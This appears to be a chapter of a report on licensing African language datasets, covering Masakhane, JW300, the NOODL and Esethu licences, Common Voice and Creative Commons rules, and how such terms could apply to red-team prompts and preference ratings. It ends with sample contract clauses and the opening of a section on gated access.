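The closest thing Masakhane has to a data-sharing policy is a list of values on its website, and two of them conflict. Under "data sovereignty", Africans should "retain ultimate ownership of that data, and know how it is used". Under "reproducibility", members publish their code and data so that others can repeat and extend the work. A team that puts a file online under CC BY supports reproducibility but gives up much of its data sovereignty, because people who download the file don't have to report how they use it.

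The *Masakhane Playbook*, which the community published in 2026, is a practical guide to making datasets. Its release checklist has seven items, from cleaning the data to "Public access ensured". The glossary defines data sovereignty as a community's control over storage, access and use, yet the checklist has no item for deciding that a dataset should stay restricted. In the May 2026 version, the licensing chapter had only headings, such as "Choosing the Right License". Masakhane's *Templates & Artifacts* offers forms for consent, contributor agreements, ownership and licensing. These help a team record its decision but don't cover who should make it or how.

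The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which the network's research foundation set up to develop data and tools for more than 50 languages, has stricter principles. According to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, projects must use data only for the purposes contributors agreed to, and communities should have a clear say in how others use the results. Yet the Hub's funding call that closed in January 2026 required outputs to be released under open licences such as CC BY, according to the grants site fundsforNGOs. These licences allow use for any purpose, so a project can follow both rules only if its contributors agreed to unrestricted use.

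Masakhane's Authorship Guidelines, which the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2024) points to, set out when a contributor is invited to be an author of a paper. The network has thought hard about credit and participation, and its practice there is worth copying. But anyone who proposes "the Masakhane model" for access to red-team data still has to write the access rules.

### JW300 and the unreleased Oshiwambo sentences

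Masakhane's members ran into copyright problems with JW300, a collection of religious texts in more than 300 languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. Much of their early translation work used this collection. Because it contained the same text in many languages, software could match the sentences and learn to translate between them. For some African languages, there was very little else online.

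Melissa Omino, a lawyer who heads CIPIT, a research centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi, told the story at a conference in Johannesburg. Omino (2025) recounts in *The NOODL license* that the researchers asked about copyright only after they had mined the text. CIPIT's lawyers found a notice on the website that specifically excluded text and data mining. The researchers asked how an American organisation could own text in languages from all over Africa and stop Africans from using it. Omino answered that this was how the law worked, and the researchers abandoned the dataset. Okorie and Marivate add that the copyright holder had JW300 withdrawn from public access, which had a major effect on research into African languages.

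The withdrawal also made research harder to reproduce. A researcher who wants to repeat a translation result from that period now needs data she has no permission to use, and having the published code does not help much. Stewards should consider this effect before closing a dataset that others have built on, even when they have every right to close it.

The episode is awkward for arguments about extraction because this time the African researchers took text without asking. They had a good reason, and nobody seems to have lost money. But they have now experienced depending on an owner who says no, and some of them have since used the same kind of right to set conditions for others.

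After JW300, Masakhane and groups such as KenCorpus, a Kenyan project, collected more of their own data, but this did not give speakers control. Omino explains that whoever makes a recording owns its copyright, so the speaker usually does not. Many funders then require release under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives the owner's rights and puts the work in the public domain. Unclear rights also remain a problem. In a student project, Gordon and Madekufamba examined 249 African language projects and rated 37% as high risk in how they handled copyright, licensing and related matters.

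One team withheld its data because it disliked the available licences. Volunteers in Namibia had written more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they could not publish the sentences "due to the lack of an African-centered data license" that would benefit the creators. The account is first-hand, because the leader of the Oshiwambo project is one of the paper's authors, but those authors were also promoting a new licence.

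Five thousand sentence pairs could give a language a usable test set, though they would not transform translation for it. The delay therefore hurt speakers as well as companies. The sentences could have been shared with named researchers under an ordinary contract while the lawyers worked on something better.

### The NOODL licence

Okorie, Omino and their collaborators launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, in Dakar in September 2024. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing a community. They object that standard open licences give everyone the same permission, although a company with its own data centres can do far more with it than a start-up in Gaborone. In one illustration, which Okorie and Omino based on conversations with African researchers, four friends build a dataset in 20 languages and their funder releases it under CC0. A large technology company then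 turns it into a translation tool that the friends' own communities can't afford.

They take their legal principle from *Blind SA*, a 2022 ruling of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not require people with visual disabilities to get permission as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. The principle is that treating people fairly sometimes means treating them differently. The analogy is good up to a point, but the court removed a burden from people who were worse off, while NOODL adds one to people who are better off. The licence also uses where people live as a rough proxy for who is better off.

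CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* goes through the five parts of the text:

- **Definitions.** The "dataset provider" is whoever grants the rights. The standard "data recipient" is a citizen and resident of a developing country. "Adapted material" is anything made from the data that would need the provider's permission.
- **Scope.** Recipients in developing countries may use, change and share the data without paying. The permission is irrevocable as long as they keep to the terms. They may not sublicense it, but anyone they pass the data to receives the same rights automatically. They may make commercial use of it only in markets outside Africa and the developing world.
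- **Conditions.** Everyone must credit the provider and share adapted versions under the same or a compatible licence. Before sending data to a richer country, a recipient must verify where the new user is. Users outside developing countries must pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before they start.
- **Liability.** The provider offers the data as it is, without promising that it is accurate or suitable.
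- **Termination.** A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to adjust.

Richer users can provide the benefit they owe in forms other than money. Okorie and Omino mention access to computers or skilled people, and joint projects in which the dataset's creators help build the product. The community that shares the data decides what it wants. This suits a university that has no budget for royalties but could offer computing time. Foreign users also cannot tell from the licence what they will owe, so they have to negotiate.

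The strangest term restricts sales. Okorie and Omino explain that users in Africa and other developing countries "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". This is presumably meant to keep speakers from having to pay for their own language. But one of the four friends in the illustration runs a start-up that builds a Dholuo voice assistant. Such a start-up has few customers outside East Africa, and under this term it would have to give the product away at home.

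Public explanations of NOODL also disagree. Omino told the Johannesburg audience that African developers get the data on CC0 terms, which would not require them to give credit, share their work on the same terms or avoid local sales. According to the published summaries, they must do all three. She described the paying user as a "multi-million dollar tech company", but in the summaries the charge depends on the user's location, so a small charity in Lisbon owes something and a rich company in a developing country does not. Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" developing countries, which would include a Kenyan student in Berlin. CIPIT's definition requires citizenship and residence, which would seem to exclude her, although it adds that the term may cover other people. A steward considering NOODL should have a lawyer read the licence itself and should tell users in writing how it applies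 to cases like the student's.

The licence comes with a "split sheet", like those songwriters use to agree on royalties. Contributors record at the start what each of them did and what percentage each should get, and the shares must add up to 100%. If a dataset earns $10,000 and the sheet gives half to 40 speakers in equal shares and half to the organisers, each speaker gets $125. Without the sheet, the money would go to the dataset provider, because the licence is between providers and users, and the speakers would depend on the provider's goodwill.

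### Esethu and the isiXhosa recordings

Rajab and colleagues drew on NOODL and the Māori Kaitiakitanga licence when they wrote the Esethu licence. Many of them work at Lelapa AI, a South African company, or at Way With Words, a transcription firm. Anyone can use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA, a standard licence that requires users to credit the source and share any adapted version under the same terms. Companies must ask for a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies and carries a fee for everyone else.

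Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. Under the first test, a Nairobi company owned entirely by American investors would pay nothing. The second test helps founders who moved abroad to raise money, but somebody has to inspect the share register, and ownership can change after the licence is signed.

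The two licences treat several ordinary users quite differently:

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan university doing research | Free | Free |
| German university doing research | Pays or offers another benefit first | Free |
| Kenyan company selling at home | Not allowed | Free, with a commercial licence |
| Brazilian company selling in Europe | Free | Pays a fee |
| German company selling anywhere | Pays or offers another benefit first | Pays a fee |

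Esethu is the better design for outside checks. A German auditor can test a speech recogniser on the data without first negotiating what she owes, provided the work is not commercial. Esethu also lets local firms sell to local customers, which is how most of them would stay in business.

The proof of concept is the Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset. Eight native speakers, four men and four women, read aloud from a South African government magazine and recorded themselves at home on laptops or a phone. They produced 10 hours of speech in 395 recordings. Rajab and colleagues used nearly eight hours from four of the speakers to fine-tune a speech recogniser from Meta. The share of words it transcribed incorrectly fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. This is encouraging for such a small dataset, but the test used 40 minutes of speech from two speakers, so the improvement could be noticeably larger or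 smaller for other people.

The eight contributors received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate, but they do not receive royalties. The commercial agreement puts all proceeds towards further datasets in isiXhosa or another African language, made through a local data partner. This creates paid work for new speakers, keeps the dataset growing, and avoids the cost of sending tiny payments to the original contributors. It also sends part of the money to the businesses that collect data, which gives them a reason to prefer new recordings to other things isiXhosa speakers might want, such as free access to the finished product. The dataset's curators still make the decisions. Rajab and colleagues speak of community ownership, but describe no vote or committee through which the isiXhosa community could overrule the curators.

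Their forecast of what the fees could achieve is far too hopeful. They project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 hours in a year, with enough work for four full-time transcribers. The stated assumptions are that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months that comes to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost. At the original cost per hour, this buys about 1.6 more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would take roughly 88 times the original cost. If the 1% were the price for one customer rather than the total revenue, the project would need about 550 customers, all paying from the first month. Some unstated assumption must account for the difference, and a funder should ask what it is.

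### Income, compliance and disputes so far

Neither licence has a published record of success or failure. Rajab and colleagues report only projected revenue. CIPIT's *NOODL* describes the launch and the first adopter but mentions no payment, breach or dispute. A dataset can be too new or too small to attract a paying customer. A company that ignores the terms is unlikely to announce it, so the lack of reported disputes is weak evidence of compliance.

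Groups are slowly adopting the licence. In April 2026, Open Future's report *NOODL* (2026) called it "an experiment" that applied to a single dataset, although Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, already listed at least three under it. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence in Kenya was the first to share one, with recordings of people reading Dholuo sentences aloud (*DhoNam* (2025)). Amara Hub followed with more than 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda (*DataTrust Africa* (2026)), and the Institute of African Digital Humanities with about four and a half hours of Lingala (*Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026)).

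The Ugandan listing shows how easily terms can conflict. The clips are listed under the NOODL licence, which lets foreign companies use the data commercially if they pay, but are described as being for research and non-commercial use. A company willing to pay would not know whether it could use them commercially.

Okorie and Omino write that once a file is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the licence terms, let alone take action against them. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data, which would be a different and much slower project. For now, the licences mainly affect users who want to behave well or whose lawyers are cautious. That still gives them some value, because large companies often have cautious lawyers.

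### Groups that chose open release or managed access

Supporters of fairer licences still publish data openly. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, helped to draft NOODL, co-founded Lelapa AI and co-wrote the Esethu paper. His group also produced Swivuriso, an openly released collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. The case for openness is strong for a collection this large, because few local universities or start-ups could afford to make their own, and a free download spares them a negotiation they might lose. It also lets several teams test their speech recognisers on the same recordings.

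Okorie and Marivate report more than 500,000 downloads of KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan text and speech, which gives some idea of the demand. The download count doesn't show how many people used the data or who profited from it, but few stewards could process even 5,000 requests by hand.

WAXAL is a speech collection that Google built with African partners. Google says in *Introducing WAXAL* that the partners "retain ownership of the data they collected", though anyone can download the whole collection under an open licence. The partners have the right to reuse their recordings and to be named as the source, but they have little left to sell to a company that can download the same files for free.

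Managed access keeps more of that bargaining power. The African Languages Lab, which gathers speech and text across many African languages, chose it over open release. Under managed access, the steward knows who has the data and can refuse someone who plans to resell it, but must handle every request. NaijaVoices, a collection of more than 1,800 hours in Nigerian languages, manages only commercial use. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* explains that researchers pay nothing, while companies sign agreements that send support back to the language communities. Gloria Emezue, who leads research on the project, calls this approach "data farming", in contrast to mining. One of the project's smaller datasets, an hour of Bible verses in the Ehugbo dialect of Igbo, uses the standard non-commercial licence (*Ehugbo TTS* (2025)), so a project can restrict commercial use without writing a new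 licence.

Okorie and Marivate think commercial pressure pushes researchers towards fewer restrictions. A ban on commercial use rules companies out, and share-alike terms deter them because they would have to publish their improvements. Even a requirement to give credit can be a problem if it exposes where personal data came from. Anyone who wants industry to take up a language may conclude that unrestricted release is the only choice. In principle, NaijaVoices has an alternative, because a separate commercial agreement can drop whichever condition the customer dislikes, but its staff must have time to negotiate.

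Funders also have concerns. At a July 2025 workshop described in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights*, participants doubted that NOODL, Esethu and similar schemes could grow without becoming bureaucratic. Marivate replied in effect that compulsory openness can also undermine a project's ability to sustain itself. Both points are fair, because a project with a single grant and no staff afterwards cannot run a licensing office or maintain its data for free forever.

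### The argument over Common Voice

Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences, is the largest test of the public-domain approach in small languages. It releases the recordings under CC0, so anyone may use them for any purpose without payment or credit. In June 2025, a session at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, discussed how this choice affects African communities.

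The opening speaker called Common Voice a digital public good but reported "an awakening and sentiment change among the language communities", according to the transcript, *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025). The session examined the intended and unintended effects of CC0. According to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems*, participants discussed companies that extract value from languages and return nothing, and whether governments could support community-led projects through their purchasing. Participants also wanted more training in technical skills and digital rights, so that communities could exercise any control they gained.

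Critics of CC0 sometimes overlook its advantages. It doesn't require attribution, which would be impractical when thousands of anonymous volunteers contribute, and a small developer in Kisumu can understand its terms without a lawyer. Researchers can combine recordings from fifty languages without checking whether fifty licences are compatible. The NOODL and Esethu licences would make that harder, because each has a share-alike rule that could prevent someone from publishing a dataset that combines data from both.

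The case against CC0 is that it may discourage future volunteers. Maseno University argues that people whose communities outsiders have exploited may not want to give data to foreign technology companies for no economic return. If it is right, open terms eventually reduce the supply of open data. The university has worked with Mozilla and Dholuo speakers to write and test a community-centred licence on Common Voice. Nobody has published a measure of how many speakers stay away for this reason, though comparing sign-ups under the two kinds of terms would be cheap.

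Mozilla has since moved Common Voice to Mozilla Data Collective, where stewards can choose among licences. A change of terms affects only new recordings. At the July workshop, Mozilla's speaker favoured "dynamic" consent, which would let volunteers update their permission as uses change. This could work only for recordings that stay on a controlled server.

### What carries over to red-team prompts and ratings

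These arrangements mainly address the harm of others profiting from a language while its speakers get nothing. Red-team data and preference ratings raise that problem too, but their contributors may also face exposure, prosecution or abuse, and a fair price for the data does not protect them from those risks.

Tiers based on location can even make matters worse. Suppose a Ugandan group writes prompts about hostility to gay people and releases them under NOODL. A Ugandan prosecutor looking for offenders could use the data for free, while a researcher in Berlin checking whether a chatbot protects gay Ugandans would have to offer a benefit first. Location helps predict who can afford to pay, but it is a poor way to tell who is dangerous, because the people most able to recognise a contributor, such as neighbours and local officials, nearly always live in the favoured region.

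Standard terms for language data also hinder protection. NOODL's free tier is irrevocable for users who comply, which conflicts with a contributor's right to withdraw. According to CIPIT's summary, providers also agree not to assert privacy and publicity rights where doing so would block a permitted use. Someone who described her own assault gives up much more by agreeing to this than someone who read out a magazine article. Share-alike rules stop later users from adding restrictions, including sensible ones. If a university improves a set of attack prompts, the licence may forbid it from sharing the new version only with vetted researchers.

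The isiXhosa dataset has only eight speakers, so 12.5% in its published figures means one person. The figures show that one speaker was born in KwaZulu-Natal, one in the Western Cape, and one was 40 years old. Someone who knew the speakers could probably work out who was who. This hardly matters when the speakers are only reading a government magazine aloud, but if they had rated answers about religion or politics, someone could have used those figures to link a belief to a named person.

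Some red-team material can still be published openly, as Masakhane's projects usually publish their data. NaijaNLP released its hate speech lexicon under CC BY, which is defensible for insults that every speaker of the language already knows. Ratings on harmless topics could be released the same way.

Esethu's reinvestment rule would suit red-team data particularly well. Slurs and attack prompts go out of date quickly, so a platform's fee could pay contributors to revise the list each year and cover their counselling. The rule would also have given Tattle a way to handle royalties without tracking down past contributors. The split sheet would work for red-team data too, provided the steward keeps it separate from the data, because attackers would want a list of who wrote what.

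Tiered terms work well for setting the price of access. A steward of sensitive prompts should ask a university in Nairobi and a company in California the same questions about purpose and security, and refuse either one if its answers are poor. If both pass, the steward charges only the company.

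## Writing a licence that can be enforced

A steward with the only copy of a dataset can refuse a bad request. Once other people have copies, the steward needs a legal ground for objecting to what they do with them. Copyright, database rights and contracts can each provide one, but all three have gaps that matter for ratings, prompts and dialect speech.

### Copyright, database rights and contracts

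Copyright protects the particular way someone has expressed something. It generally covers sound recordings, free-text reasons and prompts of more than a few words. Its advantage is that it binds even people who never agreed to the licence. Someone who finds a leaked recording on a forum needs permission to republish it, even if she has never heard of the steward.

Copyright does not cover a language, though, so nobody owns the grammar of Dholuo or the individual words in a list of slurs. A company could take the words from Tattle's list and write its own notes on them, but it could not copy Tattle's notes. A rating of 80 on a slider is a fact about what one person thought of one answer, and copyright does not protect facts. Even an AI model's answers in red-team data may be free to copy in the United States, where copyright requires a human author.

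Database rights protect the investment in a collection even if its contents are bare facts. According to Creative Commons' *Content mining*, few countries outside the EU recognise them, though Mexico and South Korea do. The EU's version generally protects only makers based in the EU, so a community organisation in Nairobi would not qualify. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice held that only spending on finding, checking or presenting data counts, not spending on creating it. A developer could argue that paying people for ratings is spending on creating data.

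A contract can cover anything, including ratings, but it binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a university shares forty speakers' ratings with a laboratory under a data use agreement, and a laboratory employee posts the file online, where a start-up finds it. The university can sue the laboratory, but the start-up never agreed to the contract, and the ratings have no copyright. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, similarly warns that a website's terms may bind visitors to the site but not people who get a copy elsewhere.

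A steward can also license only the rights it has. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people think Dolma, a large text collection, is openly licensed because the collection as a whole has an open licence. The documents inside it do not have one. A red-team dataset that includes posts from an online forum has the same problem.

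Even where copyright exists, it may not stop a developer from training on the data. Creative Commons advises that, because the law often permits AI training, a stricter licence is not an effective way to block it and may instead prevent welcome uses such as translation. American courts have yet to settle the question. In 2025, Meta won a fair use ruling against a group of authors. The same year, another judge rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries, but noted that the case did not involve generative AI.

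EU law lets research organisations mine copyrighted text they have lawful access to, and a contract cannot take that permission away. Others may mine it too unless the rights holder has opted out. A steward can still decide who gets access to the data, which usually gives it more control than any term in the licence.

### Adding restrictions to a Creative Commons licence

Many projects want a Creative Commons licence with a few bans added. Anyone may edit the licence text, but *Modifying the CC licenses* forbids using the Creative Commons name or logo for a version that adds restrictions. Putting the restrictions in a website's terms of use does not avoid this rule. A project may grant extra permissions, or offer a separate licence for uses the first does not allow, as Esethu does for commercial use.

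Besides protecting a trademark, the rule keeps the terms of every work labelled CC BY-SA the same, so users can combine works without reading each licence. A customised version is probably incompatible with the original. Keeping the CC BY-SA label on it can also undermine the steward's bans, because a user can argue that she relied on the standard licence, which allows use for any purpose. A steward who adds bans should therefore give the licence a new name, list it as a custom licence and put all the terms in one document.

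The standard licences have three other features that make them unsuitable for restricted data:

- They are irrevocable. A steward can stop distributing the data, but anyone with a copy can keep sharing it.
- They let recipients pass the data on. A steward may require a password, but the first person it admits can lawfully post the whole file for everyone else.
- They limit the licensor's privacy rights. In Creative Commons' own example, someone who licenses a photograph of herself cannot later rely on her right to privacy to have it taken down. Other people in the photograph keep their rights.

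For fields that a steward has already decided to open, none of this is a drawback.

### Three disability organisations write their own terms

*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how three disability organisations adapted Creative Commons licences for their own use. The organisations represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments, and each was assembling 400 annotated photographs of its members so that AI image generators would depict them better.

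The researchers interviewed each organisation's project leader for about 90 minutes, then taught all three about copyright and licensing in a webinar of the same length. Each leader then spent an hour filling in a worksheet with a researcher's help. The worksheet offered two starting points, the public-domain tool CC0 and the share-alike licence CC BY-SA, and the leaders added their own terms on credit, permitted uses, bans and community values.

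All three chose CC BY-SA, because they associated credit and share-alike with ownership and control. Their additions differed:

- A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments allowed AI training and "socially beneficial products and services". It prohibited changes to the photographs, partly because people had turned pictures of disabled people into jokes. Many of its members are children.
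- A second organisation allowed most settings and was considering commercial use. It banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify people, and required every use to support values such as "disability justice" and "stigma reduction".
- An American organisation of people with dwarfism banned use by the media and for-profit companies, and excluded the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries altogether. It had long refused to let companies use its material to market treatments, since its members do not want to be "altered".

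Creative Commons' policy doesn't allow any of these licences to be called CC BY-SA. The Kenyan licence also contradicts the CC BY-SA licence it starts from, which is meant to let people adapt a work and share the result. Developers normally crop and resize photographs before training, so one clause may forbid what another allows. The pharmaceutical ban is much clearer, since an outsider can tell whether a drug company has broken it. But it mentions medical research, so it could stop a hospital researcher from checking whether an image generator depicts people with dwarfism accurately.

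The leaders themselves saw that enforcement was the main weakness. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would comply, and whether Hugging Face would monitor compliance. Another asked who would act if someone misused the images. They also worried about how the licences would work in other countries, and about categories so broad that they might allow harm or block good uses. Choksi and colleagues accept that the licences provide no monitoring and no money for enforcement.

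The exercise helped people with no legal training state what they wanted, and all three leaders said they understood data governance better afterwards. It provides little evidence of whether the licences work, because nobody tested them on users or in court, and the participants were three staff members rather than the people in the photographs. Three of the five researchers work for Microsoft, whose software the organisations were using. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* says each organisation decides whether to share its images, but the project had asked these three to publish theirs.

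The data was also much easier to license than feedback. Photographs clearly have copyright, although it usually belongs to the photographer, who must transfer it to the organisation. Someone may recognise a stolen photograph on a poster. A rating probably has no copyright, and nobody can see it in a finished chatbot.

### How often terms survive copying

Two studies from Queen's University in Canada suggest that the leader of the American organisation was too optimistic in taking some comfort from the idea that people on Hugging Face are "already familiar players with licenses".

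The first study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When an application used a model, its developers dropped restrictive terms in 35.5% of cases by releasing their work under a permissive licence. The figure is for models rather than datasets, but it is a bad sign for any steward who expects later users to pass on a ban.

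The second paper, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined three very permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD. They let people do almost anything as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice. The paper traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application, then checked the items in chains where the dataset, model and application all had one of these licences.

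| Labelled with a permissive licence | Number | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" preference data was among the datasets with an MIT label but no licence text. OpenAssistant's conversation data included the licence text but named no copyright holder. Large organisations did no better than others. Only 7 of 462 items from 15 prominent organisations included both the licence text and a named copyright holder.

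Few datasets and models included everything. Only 16 of 58 models trained on such a dataset kept its copyright notice, and only 121 of 2,104 applications using such a model kept the model's notice.

These figures may make the legal position look worse than it is. A court could decide that a plain "MIT" label is permission enough, and it is not settled whether a model must carry the notices from its training data. The software looked for an exact copy of each notice, so it would have missed credit that was worded differently. The study also left out Creative Commons licences. On the other hand, it could cover only developers who disclosed their training data. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named any, so a steward could not check the rest.

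Sometimes a dataset has no stated licence terms. Imam, Belay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 African speech datasets in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages*. Most had open licences, but many of the papers describing the others did not state a licence.

A steward can fix the most basic of these faults in an afternoon. The download should include the full licence as a file, along with the steward's name and contact details. The first lines of the data file should mention the most important bans. This helps honest users comply and makes it harder for others to claim they did not know the terms.

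### Clauses for feedback and red-team data

Since licence terms seldom stay with data as it is passed on, the steward's best chance of enforcing them is a signed agreement with each user of restricted data. The agreement should cover eight matters, three of which show how easily a clause can fail because of its wording.

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | "The data is for non-commercial use only." | "You may not use the data to develop or improve a product or service that earns anyone money. You may pay contractors to help with a permitted use if they keep no copy. You may test a commercial product and publish the results, whoever pays for the test." |
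| Identification | "Users must respect the privacy of contributors." | "You may not try to find out who a contributor is, or combine the data with other information in a way that could reveal it. If you recognise someone, tell only the steward, within three days, and stop using that person's rows. These duties continue after this agreement ends." |
| Derivatives | "No derivative works." | "You may make translations, synthetic copies and models from the data for the permitted purposes. You may not give any of them to others, or use their outputs to train another model, unless the steward agrees in writing. You may publish test results and statistics that reveal nobody's identity." |

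The licence should list the kinds of use that contributors accepted and require new permission for any other use. If it relies on a phrase such as "socially beneficial", the steward may lose a dispute over what qualifies, because nearly every company believes its products benefit society.

**Commercial use.** Creative Commons' NonCommercial licences depend on the purpose of a use rather than the type of user, so a charity can break them and a company can comply. They leave room for dispute. The publisher Great Minds sued Office Depot, which had charged schools for copying teaching materials under such a licence. Creative Commons' *Additional details on the court cases in section 4.2* reports that the court found Great Minds had not shown that the copying fell outside the licence. An appeals court agreed in 2019. The strong wording settles in advance what contractors may do, and it protects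 auditors who are paid for their work.

**Redistribution.** The licence should require users to refer requests for the data to the steward instead of sharing it themselves. Users can publish the ID numbers of the rows they used, so that other approved researchers can request the same rows. If colleagues or contractors need access, the person who signs the licence should be responsible for what they do with the data.

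**Identification.** The weak wording does not specify what a user must avoid. A researcher could search the web for details of a contributor's life story and claim she respected his privacy because she told nobody. The strong wording forbids any attempt to identify a contributor and sets out what a user should do after recognising one by accident.

**Derivatives.** "No derivative works" relies on copyright's concept of an adaptation, and a reward model may not be one. Even if it is, Creative Commons says its own ban applies only when someone shares the adaptation publicly. A company could therefore keep the reward model private and sell access to a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores. The strong wording covers this chatbot, since training it uses the reward model's outputs. It also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, as long as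 the developer has signed. It cannot bind a stranger who trains on the chatbot's public answers, so the steward should consider that risk before agreeing to any public release. With a yearly list of the models a user has trained on the data, the steward would at least know which models to check.

The licence must leave users free to publish audits and criticism, including results that embarrass the steward, its partners or the community. The steward may ask to see a draft only to check for details that could identify someone, and must finish that check within a fixed time, such as 14 days.

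**Benefit sharing.** Nobody can work out how much of a chatbot's income comes from 2,000 prompts, so a promise of "a fair share of profits" is nearly worthless. The agreement could instead require $5,000 for each commercial model trained on the data, paid to a named fund within 30 days of release. NOODL and Esethu offer other ways to decide who pays.

**Termination.** A user who forgets to give credit should have time to correct the mistake, while someone who tries to identify a contributor should lose access at once. The agreement should say whether a user who loses access must delete only the data or also stop using models made from it. It should also list all the grounds for termination, because a steward that can end the agreement for any reason can punish critics.

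The agreement should also name the country whose law applies and the courts that will hear a dispute, preferably courts the steward can afford to use. Contributors usually do not sign the agreement, so in many countries they could not enforce it if the steward did nothing. English law allows a contract to give outsiders that right in a single sentence. Data protection law still applies whatever the agreement says.

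### Bans on harmful use and the auditors they can catch

Responsible-AI licences, often called RAIL, are meant to prevent harm without a signed agreement. They let anyone use a model or dataset except for listed purposes. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that nearly all of these licences prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

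Developers quickly adopted RAIL licences, which ban certain uses. In September 2022, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), 0.54% of the model collections on Hugging Face used one version, OpenRAIL. By January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24.0% of the 174,163 collections that had any licence, helped by the popularity of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) puts the later share at 12.1% of models, against 61.5% for open-source licences. Part of this apparent fall may come from differences in how the studies counted. None of these figures measures whether users obey the bans, so the 2025 paper calls for tools to track this.

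Supporters of such bans say that people will stop sharing if they cannot set any limits. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* concedes that its licences "cannot prevent extractive reuse" once a work is open. In a January 2026 keynote, also published by Creative Commons, a lawyer who had spent years in the open movement argued that the movement had confused property with morality. She said, in effect, that nobody should own facts, but that this does not make every use of them acceptable. She suggested asking whether a restriction concentrates power or spreads it.

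Supporters of open licences reply that anyone should be free to use data for any purpose. They have a good argument that this helps scrutiny, even if it sounds careless when the data is a list of slurs. Baack and colleagues value open datasets partly because auditors and researchers can use them to examine AI systems. Under an open licence, auditors don't need permission to use the data, so nobody can refuse them for being critical.

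Platforms can use a restrictive licence against people its writers never had in mind. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed two models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, one of which had "Winnie the Pooh" in its name, a common way of mocking him. Hugging Face staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence to explain a removal. The case shows that platforms can enforce a licence without a court, which supporters of bans should welcome, but also that they may remove political satire when they do.

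Wording is a particular problem in licences for red-team data. Read literally, a ban on "generating hateful content" would stop an auditor from using slurs to test whether a chatbot produces racist abuse. The second disability organisation's requirement that every use support its values could exclude a researcher who set out to show that the organisation's photographs were unrepresentative. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could ask the steward to enforce either clause.

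In its September 2026 *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, Creative Commons repeated its advice to use the most flexible licence that suits the work, but accepted that some contexts need restrictions and that licences alone cannot solve the problems AI creates. For community data, the best licence depends on how the steward releases it. If a file is public, a ban on harmful use will not stop an anonymous harasser but may deter a university with cautious lawyers, so fields that are safe enough to open should have a standard open licence. If users of restricted data must sign an agreement, the steward knows who they are and can enforce such a ban.

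Such a ban should describe what a user does to people, and leave the user's opinions and loyalties out of it. It could read:

> You may not use the data, or anything made from it, to threaten or harass anyone, to produce abuse for use outside a test, or to guess whether a person belongs to a group in order to make a decision about that person. You may provoke harmful output, try to defeat safeguards and measure discrimination in order to test a system or dataset, including one made by the steward or its partners. You may publish your findings and the examples needed to support them, but not working attacks or details that could identify a contributor. The steward may not refuse or end access because of your opinions, your funding or the findings you have published or may publish.

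The licence would not cover a harasser who calls himself an auditor, because sending abuse to real people is not testing. An auditor could work under it even if paid by the steward's fiercest critic. Because the licence bans publishing working attacks, readers would not have the prompts they need to check a finding fully. The auditor should therefore deposit those prompts with the steward, who can make them available to other approved researchers.

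The licence needs a separate exception for testing whether contributors can be identified, because the identification clause forbids it. The steward should have to allow such a test if the auditor works in a secure environment and reports any names only to the steward. The auditor may still publish how many people she identified and a general description of her method.

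## Running a gated access scheme

If every user must sign an agreement, the steward has to read, decide on and answer each request for as long as the data exists. This work stays manageable if access to each data field is only as restricted as that field requires.

### Five levels of gating

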